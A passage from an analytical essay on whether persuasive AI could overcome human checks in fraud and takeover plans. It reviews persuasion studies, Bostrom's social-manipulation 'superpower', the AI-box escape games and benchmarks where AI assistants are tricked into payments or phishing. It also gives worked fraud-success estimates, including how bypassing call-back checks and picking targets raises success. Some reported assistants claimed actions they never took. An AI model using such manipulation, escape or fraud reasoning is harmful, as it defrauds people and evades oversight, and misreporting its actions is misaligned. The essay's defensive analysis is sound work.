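Nearly every task in these experiments required little of participants. The only one that took sustained effort was in the first petition study, where people could click up to 100 times to earn money for the organisation behind the petition. Talking to the AI added 2.3 clicks on average, but this small effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out one of the eight petitions.

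The same study varied the bonus from £0.50 to £4. The conversation raised donations by 4.9% of the bonus overall, and by about 4% when the bonus was £2 or £4. Somewhat larger bonuses therefore didn't weaken the effect much, but giving away part of an unexpected £4 is very different from giving away savings. The romance-baiting experiment also used only a free app to test the trust that an AI had built over a week.

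Suspicion probably reduces the effect, although the evidence is mixed. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling people about the chatbot's persuasive intent weakened its effect on all 60 policies tested, by at least 2 points on each. The statistical method pulls the estimates for different policies towards one another, so the consistency across all 60 is weaker evidence than it seems. A label had little effect. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a change of 2 points.

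These warnings concern bias, which people may accept from someone whose arguments seem good. A clerk who suspects fraud instead needs to know whether the supplier has really changed banks, and can't learn that from 37 claims by the person asking. In the role-play with AI phone calls, the strongest warnings about scammers cut compliance by more than half, a much bigger drop than in any of the disclosure studies.

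AI seems able to persuade people whether or not its cause is honest. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The AI could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. Instructing it to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them, so the choice of model matters for a dishonest plan.

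In the same experiments, raising people's belief in a conspiracy theory had little effect on the mock social media posts they wrote, but debunking it had a large positive effect. People may hesitate to repeat in public something they only half believe.

There is less evidence about requests that harm the person who agrees to them. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, studied 233 people making financial and emotional decisions, such as what to buy or how to handle a conflict, and concluded that AI can manipulate them. But people are free to choose the wrong product, whereas an employee who breaks a payment rule could lose their job.

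The finding about prior supporters suggests that the results may not extend far to requests people recognise as forbidden, since few people will already favour such a request and need only a nudge, as the petition's supporters did. But most fraud avoids asking openly for anything forbidden. A help-desk agent already wants to get a locked-out colleague back to work, and a clerk already wants to pay suppliers on time. An AI that presents its request as part of that job may have to do little persuading, and its success would then depend mainly on whether anyone checks the story.

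## Whether better persuasion would remove the friction or only reduce it

Future AI systems will probably be more persuasive than the ones in these experiments. Some writers expect that a sufficiently capable AI could talk people into almost anything, so needing people's cooperation would hardly slow a plan down. Others expect persuasion to have a limit. A plan can also fail for reasons unrelated to how convincing the request is.

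### The case that persuasion would be enough

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an influential version of the first view in *Superintelligence* (2014). Chapter 6 lists six "superpowers" that could help an AI take control of the world. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's online guide to the chapter, one is social manipulation, which an AI could use to escape human control, win support and steer people's decisions. The others are strategy, hacking, technology research, making money and improving the AI's own intelligence.

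Bostrom counts an AI as having one of these powers only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. Beating elite debaters by 4.6 points falls far short of that. An AI that met the definition could presumably deal with a clerk easily, so the disagreement is about whether such an AI is possible. Bostrom thinks an AI that was good at AI research could give itself the other skills. His scenario doesn't depend on persuasion alone, since an AI that can hack or earn money has other ways to get past an unhelpful person.

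In a review quoted in the same guide, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objects that a large gain in intelligence doesn't necessarily bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom compares the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse. Davis asks whether it might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse. An elephant has a far bigger brain, but it can't get mice to do what it wants. The comparison is a little unfair to Bostrom, because an AI can talk to people.

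### What the AI-box games measured

In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about advanced AI, tested a narrower claim, made by people who said that no argument could persuade them to release an AI confined to a computer. In his AI-box experiment, one person plays the AI and another plays a gatekeeper who can release it. They type to each other for at least two hours, and the AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly agrees to the release.

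Yudkowsky played the AI in March and July 2002. He promised the gatekeepers $10 and $20 if they held out, and won both games. His later essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* describes three more games, against people who offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first and lost the next two, then stopped because he disliked how losing affected him.

Three wins out of five is surprising, because the gatekeeper only has to keep typing "no" and a human played the "AI". The high-stakes win is the most interesting, because that gatekeeper seems to have given up a substantial sum. But five games are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and that range doesn't account for Yudkowsky choosing his opponents.

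The players also agreed to reveal only the outcome, because Yudkowsky didn't want readers of a transcript to say they would have resisted. He has disclosed only that he used no special trick. Without transcripts, we can't tell why the gatekeepers gave in. A gatekeeper might have met an argument they couldn't answer, or might have decided that opening an imaginary box hurts nobody, and the second reason would tell us little about a clerk handling real money. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Other people have since played, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is one gatekeeper's account, but players choose whether to post about their games, so these accounts can't give us a success rate either.

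Even full transcripts of the games would show little about friction, because the rules remove most of it. The gatekeeper has to keep talking, has sole power over the decision and can't consult friends. A gatekeeper who asks for a week to think can be told that the week has passed. If the gatekeeper tests something the AI has said, the AI player announces the result. In the formula for a human step, delivery, attention and passing the check are all 100%, so the games measure only compliance.

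That was deliberate, since the dispute was about whether words alone could change the mind of someone who had firmly decided. Yudkowsky suggested variants with a committee of gatekeepers, or with gatekeepers who could report the conversation to one another. Those would be much closer to a company's payment controls, but he said he didn't have time to run them.

The game is harder than fraud in one respect. The gatekeeper must know that they are releasing the AI, whereas fraud usually succeeds because the victim doesn't know what they are agreeing to.

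### Is there a ceiling on persuasion?

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They point out that participants in one set of persuasion tests risked nothing, or at most a £20 bonus that would go to charity. Such tests don't necessarily show whether AI could get someone to do something dangerous.

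*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to their essay, calls the prediction baseless. It cites a 2025 study in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was usually more persuasive in debates than people were. But people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate, so the study doesn't answer the objection. The reply also cites suicides and an attempted assassination that followed conversations with chatbots. These cases do involve terrible harm, but there is no count of how many people had similar conversations, and the cases can't show whether AI is better at this than a manipulative human would be.

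Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about forecasting political events, because they thought human performance there was already close to the limit. That part of their prediction looks wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) describes startup founders who say their AI forecasters have made large profits, including one that turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months, and its author believes them. This should make us less confident in anyone's sense of where human limits lie, though it doesn't refute the prediction about persuasion.

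There is also an evolutionary argument for a limit. A commenter on the post *Slightly super persuasion will do* suggests that evolution selected for skill at persuasion but not at mathematics, so AI should become superhuman at mathematics long before it does at persuasion. The commenter doubts this, because language models already argue quite well, and the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues have since strengthened that doubt. But evolution would also have selected for resistance to persuasion, so the argument could still hold for requests that hurt the person who agrees.

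The reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is most persuasive about future systems. It cites the chess master David Levy's 1996 prediction that Garry Kasparov would beat the computer Deep Blue 6–0. Kasparov won that match 4–2, then lost the rematch a year later. Today's results don't set an upper bound on what AI will do. But unlike a chess player, who has to answer every move, a clerk can close an email without replying.

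Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, says that people can match AI in the debate experiments only under "artificial constraints", meaning the limits on its speed and message length. These limits were artificial in the experiments, but a clerk who reads only three lines of every email imposes much the same limit on message length.

A human-level ceiling on persuasion might not be very reassuring. The best con artists already get some people to act against their own interests, although each probably succeeds only with certain kinds of people. An AI that could choose the right approach for each person might do better than any one con artist without inventing a new technique. *Risks from AI persuasion* takes the danger seriously but leaves open whether powerful persuasion is best seen as a separate threat or as one factor among many.

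### A clerk who always says yes

We can partly answer this question without knowing whether a ceiling exists. Suppose an AI were so persuasive that every clerk who read its request believed it and every manager approved it. How often would a fraudulent change to a supplier's bank account succeed?

The earlier estimate used 24.2% for the chance that the clerk takes up the request and believes it. To separate the two, we assume the clerk takes up 60% of the messages that arrive and believes 40% of those. The second column below raises belief and approval to 100% and leaves everything else unchanged.

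| Out of 100 requests | Original estimate | Perfect persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| The filter blocks it | 50 | 50 |
| The clerk doesn't take it up in time | 20 | 20 |
| The clerk doesn't believe it | 17.9 | 0 |
| The call to the real supplier exposes it | 10.9 | 27 |
| The manager rejects it | 0.1 | 0 |
| Someone notices before the company pays | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| The fraud succeeds | 0.9 | 2.4 |

Perfect persuasion nearly triples the chance of success, but the fraud still fails more than 97% of the time. Most of the requests that the clerk would have doubted now fail at the phone call instead. If the clerk responded to every message that arrived, the chance would rise only to 4%.

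For an attacker who keeps trying the same company, the chance of succeeding before the first discovery rises only from about 4% to 8%. The clerk no longer reports any suspicious emails, but more calls to the supplier expose the fraud. Getting more messages past the filter would bring the outcome sooner but wouldn't change the 8%, because a blocked message neither succeeds nor alerts anyone.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that staff skip or mishandle the call one time in ten. Anyone who thinks better persuasion would remove the friction should reject that assumption, because a perfect persuader would presumably talk the clerk out of making the call. If that always worked, the chance of success would be 24%, ten times as high.

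A check protects against a perfectly persuasive AI only if the person being persuaded can't waive it. A rule that the clerk should call the supplier is weak protection because the clerk can ignore it, as an employee in the SEC case ignored the requirement for two people to authorise a payment. The protection is much stronger if the software holds the payment until a different employee records the call. The AI would then have to reach that employee too, or get the clerk to argue on its behalf. Even then, its persuasiveness wouldn't matter if the second employee called the real supplier.

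### When AI improves the other factors too

Holding everything except persuasion fixed understates what a capable AI could do, because it could also choose whom to contact, when, and how long to keep trying. The next table uses invented, improved rates: 90% of messages arrive, the clerk acts on 90% of those, and the company pays an invoice in time in 95% of cases.

| What changes | Chance of success at one named company |
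|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9% |
| Perfect persuasion | 2.4% |
| Perfect persuasion, with better delivery, attention and timing | 7.7% |
| Ordinary persuasion, but the company has no call-back rule | 8.7% |
| Perfect persuasion, and the clerk never makes the call | 24% |
| All of these improvements together | 77% |

If the call-back rule fails at the assumed rate, no improvement in the other steps can raise the fraud's chance of success above 10%. An ordinary fraudster gains more by finding a company without the rule than by becoming perfectly persuasive at a company that has it.

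That makes it valuable to choose the right target. An AI could study far more companies than a human team could, and the DEF CON contests suggest that employees readily give out information that seems harmless. But companies don't usually publish how carefully they follow their payment rules, and each time the AI asks an employee, it adds another human step that could raise suspicion.

Approaching more targets can raise the chance of success as much as better persuasion. If a fraudster needs to succeed with only one of 200 companies, perfect persuasion raises the chance of at least one success from 83% to 99%. A fraudster with ordinary skill could reach the same 99% by approaching about 550 companies. For plans of this type, AI doesn't need to be unusually persuasive to overcome most of the friction.

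Better timing would mainly reduce the losses from absence and unpaid invoices. An AI could wait until a payment was due, but it would first need to know the date.

Patience might be the most dangerous improvement, because it could weaken the check itself. A clerk who has exchanged friendly messages with a supplier's supposed representative for three months may feel silly calling to ask whether the person is genuine. The experiment in which volunteers chatted with an AI for a week gives some reason to take this seriously, though they were asked only to install an app. Waiting is also risky for the attacker, because the real supplier will probably contact the same clerk during those months, and a single mention of the other representative could end the plan.

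People and companies also learn from attacks. Many of those who doubted the fake tax calls at Arizona State University already knew about the scam. The small effect of phishing training suggests that individuals don't learn much from instruction, so new rules may matter more. A company that loses money and then introduces a call-back rule moves from the 8.7% row to the 0.9% row. An AI could adapt its messages much faster than companies rewrite their procedures. But better wording doesn't get past a rule that applies whatever the message says, so the attacker would have to find another weakness.

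### When the clerk is also an AI

All of this assumes that a person reads the request, but companies and individuals are starting to let AI assistants read mail, reply to it and make payments. An assistant is available at all hours, every day, so giving it the clerk's job removes much of the friction from absence and delay. The plan's success then depends on how easily an attacker can fool the assistant.

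*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 simulated frauds, half in Chinese and half in English. An AI attacker posed as someone trustworthy and tried to get an AI assistant to send money or reveal sensitive information. In the Chinese tasks, the attacker succeeded 16.9% of the time against GPT-6 and 84.3% of the time against Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In the English tasks, which didn't include GPT-6, the success rates ranged from 38.8% to 94.4%.

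These rates count any unauthorised payment, even a small one, and half the tasks offered no honest way to check the story, because either nobody was available to ask or an accomplice confirmed the lie. But the assistants rarely tried to check. No model in its standard form verified more than 32% of the claims it could have checked. Some reported actions they hadn't taken, such as calling the police.

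In the same study, adding safety instructions cut the attacker's success rate against GPT-5.4 from 18.1% to 0.6%, or one task in 160. The rate rose to 45% when the attacker's messages also contained text posing as commands to the assistant. Extra training reduced the rate for Qwen3-8B from 84.3% to 38.8%. GPT-5.4 with safety instructions still verified only 15.8% of claims, so it seems to have protected the money mostly by refusing. A company couldn't rely on that, because an assistant that refuses without checking will turn away honest suppliers too.

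*AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) found that past tests can make email assistants look safer than they are. Six assistants avoided every phishing email in a set of older public examples. The researchers then had an AI repeatedly revise its phishing emails in response to how a particular assistant behaved. Four of the six did much worse against the revised emails, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash held up fairly well. In a wider test of nine assistants, four recognised fewer than 10% of the phishing emails and went along with more than 45%.

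An attacker with access to the AI model a company uses can practise on it in private, where failures alert no one, whereas a human clerk would notice the second or third attempt. The discovery risk that the formula calculates therefore protects companies much less, because the attacker has already made most of the mistakes before contacting the first target. Many companies may also use the same assistant, so a message that fools one could fool the others.

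Suppose an assistant replaced the clerk in the supplier example. If it engaged with every message that arrived, went along with 45% of the requests and made the call only 32% of the time, the fraud would succeed in 11% of attempts, compared with 0.9% for the human clerk. The inputs come from two benchmarks with quite different tasks, so the 11% is a rough illustration rather than a forecast. The remedy is also simpler than with a person, because a company can build the payment system so that the assistant can't change an account until someone outside the conversation has confirmed the change.

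### An AI that warns the person

AI could instead add friction by watching a conversation and warning the person who might be deceived. This would be most useful to people who have no colleague or payment rule to protect them, such as the targets of romance baiting.

*Beyond Detection* (Xu, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 300 invented conversations about renting a home, 240 of them scams. The models saw each conversation a few messages at a time and could advise the renter to continue, verify, take care or stop. None explicitly endorsed a dangerous request, but the share of scams in which a model gave any warning ranged from 0% to 96.3% across the models.

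Even the higher rates should be read with caution, since a model that warned about every conversation would score 100%. Warnings also often identified the wrong problem. The strong commercial models had particular trouble when the property was real but the person offering it had no control over it. A renter told to make sure the flat exists would find that it does, and might then send the deposit more confidently. The equivalent mistake in the supplier example would be to confirm that the supplier is a real company without asking about the new account.

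The scammers' messages were fixed in advance, so they couldn't respond to a warning. A real scammer could tell the renter that the software is overcautious. The models tested were also well behind the best models of late 2026, which might give better warnings. Nobody in the experiment had to decide whether to follow the warnings, so it can't show how many losses they would prevent.

### Routes with nobody to persuade

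An attacker who gets into the payment system directly doesn't need the clerk's cooperation. Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to an opinion piece on the website of VUB, a university in Brussels. AI agents can also carry out attacks. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to an account the evaluator METR gave the following month.

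The VUB piece compares the human brain to vulnerable software, but the comparison probably suits AI assistants better than people. A software flaw can be exploited in every copy of the program until someone fixes it, while an argument that persuades one clerk may fail with another. Defenders can also use AI to find software flaws, and Anthropic has set up a programme with dozens of American organisations to fix them before attackers have similar tools.

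When a technical route is available, persuasion adds little. If an attacker has a 10% chance of getting into a company's payment system and also tries the fraudulent email, the combined chance of success is 10.8% with ordinary persuasion and 12.2% with perfect persuasion, assuming the two attempts are independent.

A technical route may still leave human steps further along, like the bank's query that stopped the theft from the City of Portland.
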